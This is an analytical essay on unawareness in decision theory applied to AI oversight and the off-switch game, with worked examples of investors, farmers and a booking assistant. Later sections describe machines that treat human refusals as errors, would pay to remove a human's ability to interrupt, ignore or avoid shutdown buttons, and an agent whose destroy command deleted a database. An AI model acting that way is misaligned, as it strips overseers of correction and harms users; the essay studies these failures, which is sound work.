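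The theorem is about failing to foresee something, not failing to understand it. Dekel and his co-authors give the example of a doctor who, fifty years before they wrote, did not foresee a disease like AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, so the plausibility condition describes her only before anyone asks.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues for revising one of the conditions, necessitation, and *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) avoids the result by slightly weakening one of the axioms. The two best-known solutions each drop one of the two underlying assumptions instead.

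### Limiting the sentences a person can entertain

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) offered several logics for humans or machines with limited powers of reasoning. In one of them, a person has to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. The logic keeps an ordinary state space and adds, for each person in each state, the set of sentences she is aware of. She knows a sentence implicitly if it is true in every state she considers possible. She knows it explicitly if she is also aware of it.

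In the earlier example, the owner of a firm has thought of a lawsuit but not of an innovation, and the buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. There are four states, one for each combination of whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation. The owner's awareness set contains every sentence built from "there is a lawsuit", and the buyer's contains every sentence built from "there is an innovation". "There is a lawsuit or there isn't" and "there is an innovation or there isn't" are both true in all four states, but the owner explicitly knows only the first. The logic avoids the theorem by allowing a person to be aware of only one of two sentences that are true in exactly the same states.

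Economists usually assume that someone is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of all the basic claims in it, but the logic doesn't require this. Schipper suggests that without this assumption, the logic could represent people who read only the first few results of an online search, by letting them be aware of a list in one order but not in another.

He finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret, though, because it is like Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. The model also describes the buyer's situation from an outsider's point of view. If we showed her a diagram of the model, she would see the lawsuit and become aware of it.

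Schipper allows that his first objection is weaker when the model is about other limits on reasoning. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), which extends Fagin and Halpern's logic, uses the example of students who have all learned the same geometry but solve a problem only if the right facts come to mind. Implicit knowledge makes good sense there. It may also make sense for a language model, which might correctly explain the danger of an old state file if asked, even though the danger had no influence on the command it had just proposed.

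### A lattice of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, give up the assumption that every state settles every question. They replace the single state space with several, ordered from poor to rich by the questions their states can answer. For the owner and the buyer there are four:

```
          Lawsuit?  Innovation?
               (4 states)
              /          \
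        Lawsuit?        Innovation?
       (2 states)       (2 states)
              \          /
              No questions
               (1 state)
```

Each line is a projection, which maps a state in the richer space to one in the poorer space by deleting the answers that the poorer space leaves out. "Lawsuit, no innovation" becomes "lawsuit" on the left and "no innovation" on the right. Both become the single blank state at the bottom.

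"There is a lawsuit" is true in three of the nine states, one on the left and two at the top. It is false in another three. In the remaining three, the two on the right and the blank one, it is neither true nor false because the question cannot come up. A person is unaware of the lawsuit when all the states she considers possible are of this last kind. This differs from believing that there will be no lawsuit, which requires states in which the sentence is false.

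Whichever state at the top is true, the owner considers the two states on the left possible. His view of the buyer depends on what she considers possible in those two states. She has not thought of the lawsuit, so in both she considers only the blank state possible. The owner therefore thinks the buyer has neither question in mind. He is right that she is unaware of the lawsuit, but he cannot conceive of her thinking about the innovation, because nothing in his space describes an innovation. Likewise, the buyer thinks the owner has neither question in mind. In such models generally, someone can think about another person's awareness of E only if she is aware of E herself.

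As a result, each of them misunderstands why the other wants to trade. The share price is $100. If the owner thinks a $20 loss from the lawsuit is as likely as not, he values a share at $90, and the buyer similarly values one at $110. She offers $100 and he accepts. Each assumes that the other values a share at exactly $100 and is indifferent to trading. Schipper points out that this explanation would fail if the buyer had to pay a tax of $1 a share, because the owner would then see her paying $101 for something he thinks she values at $100.

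The lattice satisfies all three conditions on unawareness, so the proof has to fail at its last step. "The buyer does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" used to be true in every state, but now it is true only in the six states where the question of the lawsuit can come up. In those states it is still a tautology about the lawsuit, and in the lattice, being aware of an event is the same as knowing the tautologies about it. The proof therefore concludes only that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, which it assumed at the start, so there is no contradiction.

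### Missing distinctions and missing outcomes

A person's list of possibilities can be incomplete in two ways. One is that it treats several states as one. *Probabilistic Unawareness* describes Pierre, who is thinking about a house and never asks himself whether there is an airport within a kilometre of it. His list combines states that differ only in the answer to that question. It still covers every real situation, but some of its entries are too coarse.

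This does no harm if the merged states are equally good. Otherwise the value he attaches to them may be wrong. The conservationist from earlier gave a probability of 0.4 that the moth would eat the prickly pear, and valued that outcome at 10. Suppose that half of this probability covers the case where the moth also eats native plants, which she would value at −30. Her 0.4 is still correct, but the state is worth −10 on average. The expected utility of releasing the moth is therefore 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−2) = −5.2, not the 2.8 she calculated.

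The other way is to leave an outcome out altogether. This would be her mistake if her first column meant "the moth eats the pear and nothing else changes". A moth that also eats native plants would then not belong in either column, and her probabilities would add up to one over a list that leaves out something that could happen. To repair a missing distinction, she can split a column and divide its probability between the parts. To add a missing outcome, she has to take probability away from the columns she already has, and her old table doesn't tell her how much to take from each. (A later section deals with this, and another shows how merged states can make new information harmful.)

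The same mistake can often be described in either way. "The duplicates are deleted" includes what happened to Grigorev if it leaves open what else is deleted, but not if it means that only the duplicates are deleted. The lattice always uses the first description, because every state in a richer space projects onto some state in each poorer one. A missing outcome then appears as an error in the payoffs. For example, the owner's state "no lawsuit" merges a state where the shares are worth $100 with one where they are worth $120, and he prices them at $100 in both.

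### Knowing that something is missing

In the models so far, a person who is unaware of something has no idea that anything is missing, but real people often realize that something is. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* gives the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of helpful things that she is not, but she couldn't name any of them.

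They represent this by adding "there is some sentence x such that…" to Fagin and Halpern's logic. Writing X for explicit knowledge and A for awareness, the doctor's situation is

X(∃x ¬Ax)

which means that she knows there is something she is unaware of. The order of the symbols is important. ∃x X(¬Ax) would mean that there is some particular thing she knows she is unaware of, which is what KU introspection rules out.

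The doctor in this logic is sure that she is missing something, but most of us are less sure. Halpern and Rêgo (2009) acknowledge in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* that their first logic could not describe someone who wonders whether she has thought of everything. All its states share one language, so if she knows which sentences she is aware of, she is missing something either in every state she considers possible or in none of them. They solve this by letting the language differ from state to state.

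*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) uses "shadow propositions" as placeholders for whatever a person cannot name. She might consider two states possible, one with a placeholder that somebody else understands and one without. She can give each state a probability and connect the placeholder to things she does understand. An AI modelled in this way could believe that the overseer will probably refuse if she has noticed a problem the AI has missed. Without the placeholder, the AI might attribute an odd refusal to error. In a similar case from the paper, someone who is confident he has thought of everything sees another person act strangely and concludes that she is irrational. After discovering something he had missed, he thinks it more likely that she had a reason.

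It is even possible to estimate how likely something new is. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a rule that statisticians developed for the discovery of new species. Suppose that an overseer keeps a record of what caused each failure of a system. Under this rule, the probability that the next failure has a cause she has never seen is

(α × number of different causes so far + θ) / (number of failures so far + θ)

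where θ reflects how strongly she expected new causes at the start, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how far past surprises make her expect more. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the probability after 99 failures is 1%, however many causes she has seen. With α = 0.5, θ = 1 and 20 different causes, it is 11%. The rule suits failures that arise in much the same way throughout, a condition that may no longer hold once developers replace the system with a new version.

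Although she can assign an 11% chance to a new cause, she cannot say whether it will be trivial or disastrous, which of her options would avoid it, or what the AI should watch for. She would have to guess its value to calculate its expected utility in the usual way.

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, concludes more bleakly that a rational person can never know whether she knows everything. He uses a single state space and drops necessitation, but keeps monotonicity and the rule that whatever a person knows is true. Let ¬K(Ω) be the event that her knowledge is incomplete. If she knew this event, it would be true, so she would not know Ω. But by monotonicity she would also know Ω, which is a contradiction, so she can never know that her knowledge is incomplete. The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the model. By monotonicity, a person who does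 not know Ω knows nothing at all, including that her knowledge is incomplete. Dekel and colleagues found the same defect in such models, and Halpern and Rêgo's doctor example avoids it.

### Who has thought of the outcome

Humans and an AI system can each be aware or unaware of a given outcome of the system's action, which makes four combinations. The table shows how well a single shared state space can describe each one.

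| | The AI has thought of it | The AI has not thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer has thought of it** | Describes it fully | Cannot describe it: the AI needs a poorer space |
| **The overseer has not thought of it** | Cannot describe it: the overseer needs a poorer space | Matches how both sides reason, but cannot show that anything is missing |

A common state space cannot represent a case in which only one side has thought of an outcome, because the space would have to both contain the outcome and leave it out. If the space contains the outcome, both sides are aware of it and can differ only in their information and their probabilities. This is true of all the versions of the off-switch game described so far, including those in which each side has private information. If the space leaves the outcome out, neither side is aware of it, and the model does not distinguish this from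 the outcome being impossible.

Even when an AI and its overseer have both thought of an outcome, a model with a common state space also assumes that each takes the other's awareness of it for granted. Heifetz and colleagues built their lattice of state spaces partly for cases where one person is aware of an issue but unsure whether another is. An AI in that position would not know whether the overseer had considered the outcome before approving.

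The lattice also shows when the AI and the overseer can recognise their situation. If only the AI has thought of the outcome, it can work out that the overseer's answer will not account for it, and can tell her about it. If only the overseer has thought of it, she can see what the AI is missing, but the AI can at best suspect that she has a reason for refusing that it cannot name. If neither has thought of it, they cannot recognise that they are both missing it.

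Grigorev's accident belongs in the bottom row, but the column is less clear, because Claude Code may have known about the danger only in the implicit sense. If the agent was considering the danger, an instruction to report every serious risk might have saved the database. Otherwise, the instruction would not have helped, but a Terraform plan would still have listed the database.

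## When more information makes an unaware decision-maker worse off

More facts can leave a decision-maker worse off if she hasn't thought of everything. Under Good's theorem, free information never lowers expected utility, but the theorem has exceptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists several. For example, other people may react to what she has learned in ways that hurt her, or her choice may change how likely the states of the world are.

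The economist Spyros Galanis describes another exception in *The Value of Information under Unawareness* (2015). His decision-maker acts alone, has the right probabilities for everything she has thought of, and knows the payoff of each of her options. Learning more can still make her worse off, because she thinks of something in some states but not in others.

### Two investors and a share

Galanis's example has three states, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a share that an agent can choose whether to buy. He compares two agents who are alike except that one learns more. The less informed agent earns 0.4 on average and the better informed agent only 0.1.

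An example with illustrative payoffs produces the same figures. The share is in a toy maker that will recall a product (probability 0.3), have a slow year (0.3) or have a good year (0.4). Buying the share gains 1 in a good year and loses 1 otherwise. The two investors, Ann and Beth, are both aware of all three cases and know their probabilities and payoffs. Beth also learns from an inspection report whether there will be a recall.

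Analysts discuss the possibility that the toy maker could sell abroad only in good years, and neither investor thinks of it unless she hears it from them. The possibility doesn't affect what the share pays, but an investor who hears of it can work out that this must be a good year.

| | Recall (0.3) | Slow year (0.3) | Good year (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from buying | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Has the investor thought of overseas sales? | No | No | Yes |
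| What Ann considers possible | All three | All three | Good year |
| What Ann does | Nothing | Nothing | Buys |
| What Beth considers possible | Recall | Slow or good year | Good year |
| What Beth does | Nothing | Buys | Buys |

In a good year, Ann hears about overseas sales, draws the right conclusion and buys. Otherwise she hears nothing and keeps her original probabilities. Buying then seems worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so she doesn't buy the share. She buys exactly when she should and earns 0.4 on average.

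Beth makes the same choices as Ann in a good year or if there is a recall. But in a slow year, her report rules out a recall, and she correctly conditionalises on this. Her probability of a good year rises from 40% to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. Buying now seems to be worth about 0.14, so she buys and loses 1. Her average is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

The report is accurate and Beth's arithmetic is correct, but she misses that her own awareness is evidence, called an awareness signal. An investor can use this signal only if she has thought of overseas sales. She can then imagine not having thought of them, and so rule out the years in which she wouldn't have. If she hasn't thought of them, she can't notice that nobody is discussing them, so she can't rule out a good year.

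Ann misses the same evidence. In a slow year she thinks a good year is 40% likely, when she should infer from the analysts' silence that the chance is zero. The mistake does her no harm at first, because the danger of a recall is enough to stop her from buying. Beth's report removes that danger from consideration but doesn't correct the mistake.

Good's proof requires evidence to form a partition, and Beth's does not. In a slow year she considers both a slow year and a good year possible, but in a good year she considers only a good year possible, so the good year is in two cells. In a slow year she learns correctly within her poorer state space, but she leaves out a fact that only the richer state space can express.

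It would be wrong to conclude that information is bad for unaware people in general. We can see this by changing when the investors think of overseas sales:

| When they think of overseas sales | Ann's average | Beth's average | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only in good years | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Always | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the idea never occurs to them, Ann never buys and Beth buys whenever there is no recall, so the report helps. If they always have the idea in mind, both can notice whether analysts are discussing it, and the report adds nothing they need. The report does harm only when their awareness of the idea varies with the state.

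### Why she cannot see the loss coming

Suppose Beth has to decide in advance whether to order the report, and overseas sales have not yet occurred to her. Without the report, she expects to leave the share alone and get 0. With the report, she expects to leave the share alone if there is a recall and buy otherwise, for an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. So she would pay up to 0.1 for a report that will actually leave her 0.3 worse off.

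Her calculation looks like a standard application of Good's theorem. As far as she can tell, the report divides the states into "recall" and "no recall", and she will conditionalise on whichever she learns. To find the error, she would have to know that a certain idea occurs to her only in good years, and she can't consider that idea without having it.

Experience could help her. If she faced the same decision every year and kept records, she would find that she lost money whenever the report ruled out a recall and nothing new had come to mind. She would have expected a good year in 57% of these cases and seen none. She could then stop buying in such years without knowing what she was missing, perhaps by using a placeholder like the one Halpern and Piermont propose. Learning this way is harder when people make a decision only once, or when the first mistake does great damage.

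Some benefits of greater awareness are easier to anticipate. London and Mohseni study people who can stop to examine their options and values more closely before choosing. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. Each sees only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. When they think harder about what "dividing it" might mean, they find that the arborist mostly wants the seeds and the baker mostly wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that suits both.

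The baker can expect to gain from this before knowing what she will find. Suppose she values a share of the orange at 5 and suspects there are two ways of dividing it, one worth 8 to her and the other worth 2. She can't yet say how they differ. If she thinks she will be able to choose between them, she expects to gain 3 by working out what they are. London and Mohseni prove that the expected gain is positive under broad conditions. One condition is that her present valuation equals the average of what she expects it to be after reflection. The example meets this condition because 5 is halfway between 2 and 8.

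The baker knows she may be missing something, and she discovers a new option. Beth doesn't suspect that she is missing anything, and the idea she lacks would help her understand the world but give her no new options.

### When information is safe again

Either of two conditions is enough to guarantee that someone like Beth does at least as well as someone like Ann.

One is that her other information already determines how much she is aware of. Suppose the report told Beth whether it was a good year, not whether there was a recall. She would already know everything she could have learned from the analysts' silence, so overlooking that silence would do no harm.

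The other is that how much she is aware of is unrelated to the payoffs, given her other information. Suppose analysts were just as likely to discuss overseas sales in a slow year as in a good one. Once the report had ruled out a recall, their silence would not be evidence either way, and Beth's 57% would be the right probability even when the idea had not occurred to her.

The same argument works for both conditions. Beth has all of Ann's evidence plus the report, so she could always choose as Ann would. If the evidence Beth overlooks is worthless, she makes the best possible use of everything she has, which can't be worse than copying Ann.

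It may be hard to know whether either condition holds for a human overseer. The first requires her reports to cover whatever her lack of ideas would reveal, and she can't check this for ideas she doesn't have. The second could easily fail. If warnings usually prompt people to think of new problems, then not having thought of any is weak evidence that no warning has appeared, and the kind of warning it would have been may matter a good deal.

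### An overseer who ignores what a request reveals

Learning more can also hurt an overseer who has all the relevant concepts. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant of their off-switch game in which the human doesn't consider why the machine is asking her. In the table below, the machine sees the column and the human sees the row. All six combinations are equally likely, and switching the machine off yields 0.

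| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she knows exactly which row she is in, she says yes only in row 1, because row 2 averages −0.5. The machine then does best by always asking, which gives an average payoff of (1 + 1) / 6, or 1/3.

Now suppose she can tell only whether she is in row 3. The other two rows together average 0.25, so she says yes unless she is in row 3. The machine can predict this, so it asks her in case A and switches itself off in case B, and the average payoff rises to (1 + 2) / 6 = 1/2. More detailed information about the row therefore makes her worse off.

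If she knew that the machine asked only in case A, she would also say yes in row 2, so she could see the exact row and still get 1/2. Garber and colleagues call a human who ignores this "unaware" of the machine, but her problem differs from Beth's because she has thought of both cases. Explaining when the machine asks could correct her mistake, while Beth would first need to hear about overseas sales.

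### What it is worth to have thought of everything

Galanis points out an important limit to his own model, which is that the agent fully understands her payoffs. The idea that Beth lacks is useful only as a clue. His model therefore excludes someone who insures a house against fire and has never thought of earthquakes. An earthquake would change what the house and the policy are worth, so she doesn't fully understand what she is buying. Overseers may often be in her position. (The next section puts missing payoffs into the off-switch game.)

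Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, considers a case more like hers, because his decision-maker leaves a whole state out of her calculations. He defines the value of awareness as how much her expected return improves when she considers every state when choosing. The value of information is how much it improves further when she also learns which state is true before she chooses.

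Quiggin's basic example has two equally likely states, which could be a wet and a dry season for a farmer. If she prepares for only one season, she harvests 100 tonnes if it comes and nothing if the other does. She can also prepare for both and harvest h tonnes either way, where h is between 50 and 100. In Quiggin's example, this is the best plan for someone who knows about both seasons but not which is coming.

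- If she has never thought of dry seasons, she prepares only for wet weather. Her harvest is 100 half the time, so she averages 50.
- If she has thought of both seasons, she prepares for both and gets h.
- If she also knows which season is coming, she prepares for that one and always gets 100.

The value of awareness is therefore h − 50 and the value of information is 100 − h, so they add up to 50 for any h.

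| Harvest when she prepares for both seasons | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Almost 100 | Almost 50 | Almost 0 |

The harvest is 50 if every field she prepares for dry weather is useless in wet weather. Dividing the land then makes her harvest steadier but no larger on average, so just knowing that dry seasons exist doesn't raise her expected return, and she needs a forecast to do that. In economic terms, the two harvests are substitutes.

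If she can protect against drought while hardly reducing her harvest in wet years, perhaps by digging a pond, the harvest is close to 100. The harvests are now complements, and a forecast is almost worthless to her because once she has thought of a drought, she will dig the pond with or without the forecast.

With more than two states, Quiggin proves that the sum is

Σ p(s) × (1 − p(s)) × m(s)

where p(s) is the probability of state s and m(s) is the most she can get in it. A fully aware and informed person gets m(s) in whichever state occurs, for an average of Σ p(s) × m(s). Quiggin assumes that someone with minimal awareness has only one state in mind, and that the probability of its being state s is also p(s). She gets m(s) only if the state she has in mind is the one that occurs, so her average is Σ p(s)² × m(s). Subtracting this from the first average gives the formula. For the farmer,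 it gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 50.

The sum is constant across problems with the same probabilities and the same best outcome in each state. People may still need more information as they become more aware. For example, a farmer who has just thought of droughts may want a forecast for the first time.

Quiggin also considers someone who fails to distinguish the two seasons, rather than someone who leaves one out. If she considers only plans that give the same harvest in both, she will choose h anyway, so the value of awareness is zero in this example. In general, the value of awareness equals the expected return she gives up by sticking to plans without risk. How much she loses by missing an idea therefore depends partly on what she does without it.

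### Why the two models disagree

Information can't do harm in Quiggin's model because nobody receives it until they are fully aware. The farmer first learns that there are two kinds of season, and only then hears the forecast, so Good's theorem applies. Her awareness also doesn't vary with the weather, so it gives her no evidence to misread. In Galanis's model, by contrast, the investor receives the report while she is still missing an idea, and whether she is missing it depends on the state.

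If the farmer had not yet thought of dry seasons, a forecast of wet weather would change nothing, since she was already preparing for wet weather. A forecast of dry weather would help her, because she would become aware of dry seasons and learn that one was coming.

Quiggin's value of awareness, which is never negative, compares someone who is missing states with someone who has thought of them all. Becoming aware of only some of the missing states can do harm. In the earlier example of the $100 share, the possible lawsuit and the possible innovation cancel out on average, so an owner who has thought of neither is right to refuse an offer of $95. If someone mentions only the lawsuit, the owner accepts and loses $5 on average, even though what he heard is true and he has become more aware.

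### More data or a missing concept

More data changes the probabilities an overseer assigns to known possibilities, while a new concept adds possibilities to consider. *Ambiguity and awareness*, by Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, separates these two changes in a model of someone who works with several sets of probabilities at once. When she receives information without becoming more aware, she updates each set in the usual way. When she becomes more aware, her state space expands and she generally considers fewer sets of probabilities.

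The two remedies suit different problems. An overseer who wonders whether a command will touch a live database needs data, and she can ask for it. If the database hasn't crossed her mind, she won't ask, and more detail about what she is already considering may only make her more confident. This could happen when an AI system honestly checks for every fault on her list. Each clean result removes a reason to refuse, as Beth's report did. Whether this makes her decisions worse depends on what was holding her back and what she has failed to consider, so Galanis's example is a reason to test such reports, not to withhold them.

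Quiggin's result suggests where a missing concept is likely to do the most harm. Like the farmer's pond, Grigorev's independent backups cost little, but he could not see the need for them without first thinking of a command that deleted the database and its automatic backups together. An overseer with time to inspect only one of ten systems is more like the farmer whose fields suit only one kind of weather. She may know that any of the systems could fail, but she lacks information about which one will.

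A single message can supply data, a concept or both. Grigorev knew that a missing state file had caused the first error that evening. Suppose Claude Code had truthfully told him, before running the destroy command, that a state file was now in place. This might have reassured him, because it resolved the problem he knew about, even though that file was what made the command dangerous. If Claude Code had added a few words saying that the file described the course platform, he would probably have stopped the command.

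## The off-switch game with an outcome that someone has not thought of

In Russell's hotel example, Rob does better by asking Alice before booking, because her answer shows whether the booking is good for her. Her answer can show this only if she has thought of everything that makes the booking good or bad. To see what happens when she hasn't, we can add one outcome to the example and vary who has thought of it.

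No published version of the off-switch game seems to include an outcome that someone has not thought of. Recent work extends the game in other ways. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) looks at limited rationality and at options that a person cannot compare. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether willingness to accept shutdown carries over from one machine to several. We could write a model with an unforeseen outcome using the general framework in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), a game tree that also records which courses of play each player is aware of at each point. The closest studies of machines concern robots whose model of human preferences lacks something that people care about. We constructed the model that follows as an illustration, with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.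 It shows what can happen but does not estimate how often.

### Neither of them has thought of it

With Russell's range of −40 to 60, booking outright seems to be worth 10, asking first 18, and doing nothing 0. Alice would agree with these figures before looking at the hotel.

Now suppose that one booking in ten goes wrong in a way that has not occurred to either of them. The booking site enrols the guest in a travel club, and Rob, which pays Alice's bills, keeps paying the club's fees. Alice ends up with −300, however much she likes the room. The club has nothing to do with her taste in hotels, so she still says yes 60% of the time. The true values are:

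- Booking outright: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−300) = −21
- Asking first: 0.6 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−300)) = −1.8
- Doing nothing: 0

According to the original theorem, asking is never worse than acting or doing nothing. Here, only the comparison with acting still holds. Asking is 19.2 better than booking outright, because every booking that Alice refuses would be bad for her even without the club, which can only make it worse. Her refusals also prevent four in ten of the enrolments, though she doesn't know it. But the bookings she approves are now worth −3 on average, so doing nothing would be better than asking.

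Asking does give them some protection. With a loss of 300, booking outright is worse than doing nothing if the club turns up in more than about 3% of bookings, while asking first is worse only above about 9%.

An unforeseen benefit has the opposite effect. If the surprise were worth 300 to Alice instead of −300, booking outright would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 39, and asking would be worth 0.6 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 300) = 34.2, so Rob would do better not to ask. All of Alice's approvals would be right, but some of her refusals would be wrong. So when neither side has thought of an outcome, how much we can trust the overseer's yes or no depends on whether it is good or bad.

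### A stop that nobody expects to need

Suppose Alice can also interrupt Rob after it has booked. She notices an unfamiliar charge on her card, looks into it and stops the payments, which cuts her loss from 300 to 50. Asking is now worth 0.6 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−50)) = 13.2.

| | What both of them calculate | True value without the stop | True value with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book outright | 10 | −21 | 4 |
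| Ask first | 18 | −1.8 | 13.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Rob asks first, the stop is worth 15, which is the chance that Alice approves the booking (0.6) times the chance of the club (0.1) times the loss she avoids (250).

Alice can use the stop without having foreseen the club, because the charge makes her aware of it. But until the charge appears, she has no reason to keep the stop. As far as she can tell, any booking she approves is good for her and will stay good, so she expects never to interrupt one. Rob reasons the same way, so both think that asking is worth 18 with or without the stop, and they value the stop at zero.

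They would therefore give up the stop for any saving, however small. If the site offered them a discount worth 1 on average for a payment authorisation that nobody could revoke, they would accept and expect to get 19. They would actually get −0.8, when they could have had 13.2. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave list free feedback among the assumptions behind the original result, along with a single round of play and a rational human. In the original game, though, Rob expects to gain 8 from asking, so he would still ask if doing so reduced his payoff by less than that. Here there is no expected gain to outweigh the discount lost by keeping the stop. This is a reason to make the stop a right they cannot trade away for small savings, as discussed in a later section.

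*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a similar mistake. A colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras without realising that people may breed cobras to collect it. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but with the bounty he actually gets −5. Because he is certain of his model of the world, he sees no value in exploring. By the same reasoning, he would see no value in being able to repeal the bounty, even though repealing it would return him to −2.

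Halpern and colleagues also suggest how someone might allow for surprises without being able to describe them. She guesses the probability ξ that an action will lead to something her model cannot explain, and the value v\* of such a surprise. She then values the action at

ξ × v\* + (1 − ξ) × (its value if there is no surprise)

Their v\* is the same for every action, so it can't distinguish a surprise that Alice can interrupt from one that she can't. We would need a separate guess for each. Suppose she and Rob guess that 2% of bookings lead to a surprise, and that being able to stop would then save 100 on average. The stop seems to be worth 0.6 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.2, which is enough for them to turn down the discount. Both guesses are much too low, but they still lead to the right decision. Guesses can also be too high, in which case Alice would pay for stops that she doesn't need. The rule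 for predicting new kinds of failure could help her estimate the 2%, but not the 100.

Alice may also want the stop for an ordinary reason, such as being able to cancel if she falls ill. If this alone makes it worth 2 to her, she will refuse the discount, and she gets protection from the club as a side effect. So people are more likely to keep a stop if it has some everyday use.

### When a stop is worthless or harmful

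The figure of 15 assumes that Alice always notices the club in time and never interrupts a good booking. Let q be the chance that she notices in time, and f the chance that she interrupts an approved booking that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose that any interruption leaves her with −50. A mistaken one then costs her 80 on average, because the booking would have been worth 30. The value of the stop is

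0.6 × (0.1 × 250q − 0.9 × 80f) = 15q − 43.2f

If the club takes all its fees on the first day, the charge appears on her card only after the harm is irreversible, so q is zero and the stop is worthless. If she notices in time half the time and makes no mistakes, the stop is worth 7.5. Asking is better than doing nothing only if she notices in time in at least 12% of cases.

Even if she always notices the club, the stop does more harm than good if she mistakenly interrupts more than about 35% of the good bookings. This limit falls as the club becomes rarer, to about 3% if only one booking in a hundred leads to it.

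Stopping can also cause damage itself, as when Grigorev cancelled the first Terraform command and was left with duplicates. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports two conditions that Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023. The system should keep the human informed enough to ask for shutdown when it would help, and shutting down should do no harm. In our model, the first condition raises q and the second reduces what she loses by stopping. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats the problem as dependent on circumstances, since how we want a machine to respond to a shutdown request may vary with them.

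Before the first enrolment, an overseer's records can show how often she has interrupted good bookings, but they can't show any benefit from the stop. She can measure f but not q, so a review at that point would make the stop appear to have only drawbacks.

### Only Alice has thought of it

The case is different when only the human has thought of the outcome, because her answers take it into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in a footnote that a machine that lacks some key fact may choose something the human knows to be disastrous. They leave the study of errors in the machine's model to future work.

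This example uses Neth's more confident Rob, whose range is −10 to 90. Alice knows about travel clubs, recognises the sites that use them, and refuses to book through those sites. Rob has never thought of travel clubs, and Alice only says yes or no.

Rob expects her to refuse 10% of the time, but its records show that she refuses 19% of the time. The only thing in its state space that could justify a refusal is her opinion of the hotel, so it attributes the extra refusals to error. It concludes that she wrongly turns down one good booking in ten. Its estimates are:

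- Booking outright: 40
- Asking first: 0.9 × 40.5 = 36.45

So Rob stops asking. But booking outright is really worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−300) = 6.

Rob's estimate of the value of asking happens to be correct, because if Alice turns down one in ten otherwise good bookings, that value falls by a tenth whether her reason is good or bad. But Rob misjudges what would have happened if it had ignored her.

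The theorem still holds for the true payoffs, because Alice knows everything that matters and answers rationally. Asking is worth 30.45 more than booking outright. But Rob acts on its own estimates, and by those estimates asking is worth 3.55 less. Rob therefore no longer has an incentive to ask, even though asking would be best for Alice.

A less confident Rob would keep asking. With the original range of −40 to 60, Rob would estimate that asking is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, still more than 10. In general, Rob stops asking when it thinks Alice wrongly refuses more than L / G of the good bookings, where G and L are the expected gain and loss defined earlier. This threshold is 44% for the original range and about 1.2% for this one. The second figure is close to Neth's threshold, although Neth's Alice also approves bad bookings by mistake.

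Hearing a refusal doesn't change the confident Rob's mind. After a no, it thinks the booking is still worth about 18.7 on average:

(0.09 × 45 + 0.1 × (−5)) / 0.19 ≈ 18.7

The true average is about −160, because more than half of her refusals are about the club.

Rob would also undervalue Alice's ability to stop it later. Suppose Rob books without asking, but Alice can interrupt a booking, at a loss of 50, when she sees that a club is involved. Rob expects her to interrupt one booking in ten for no reason, which lowers its estimate from 40 to 31. It would give up as much as 9 to remove her ability to interrupt, but that ability is actually worth 25, because it raises the true value of booking outright from 6 to 31. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a machine that treats its goal as settled counts a human override only as a loss.

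Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of how much such an error can matter. A machine has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, which makes it count a possible loss of 50 as a large gain. The loss occurs in half of the cases with the error, so the average loss from the error is 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2. A shutdown button doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty machine ignores it. If the machine shuts down automatically on command, the human can get 0.9 on average. But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works, the faulty version does so and the expected payoff is negative again. Carey concludes that the original theorems would require a machine "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter". Rob's uncertainty about Alice's taste in hotels doesn't help with a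 club that Rob has never thought of.

### Mistaking a reason for an error

Rob's problem also appears in the simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). A robot uses a person's orders to infer what she wants, and may disobey if it thinks it can do better for her. When the robot's model left out some features that she cared about, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more and still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer models with too many features to models with too few. A richer model could help Rob if it happened to cover travel clubs, but its designers can't deliberately add a feature that they haven't thought of.

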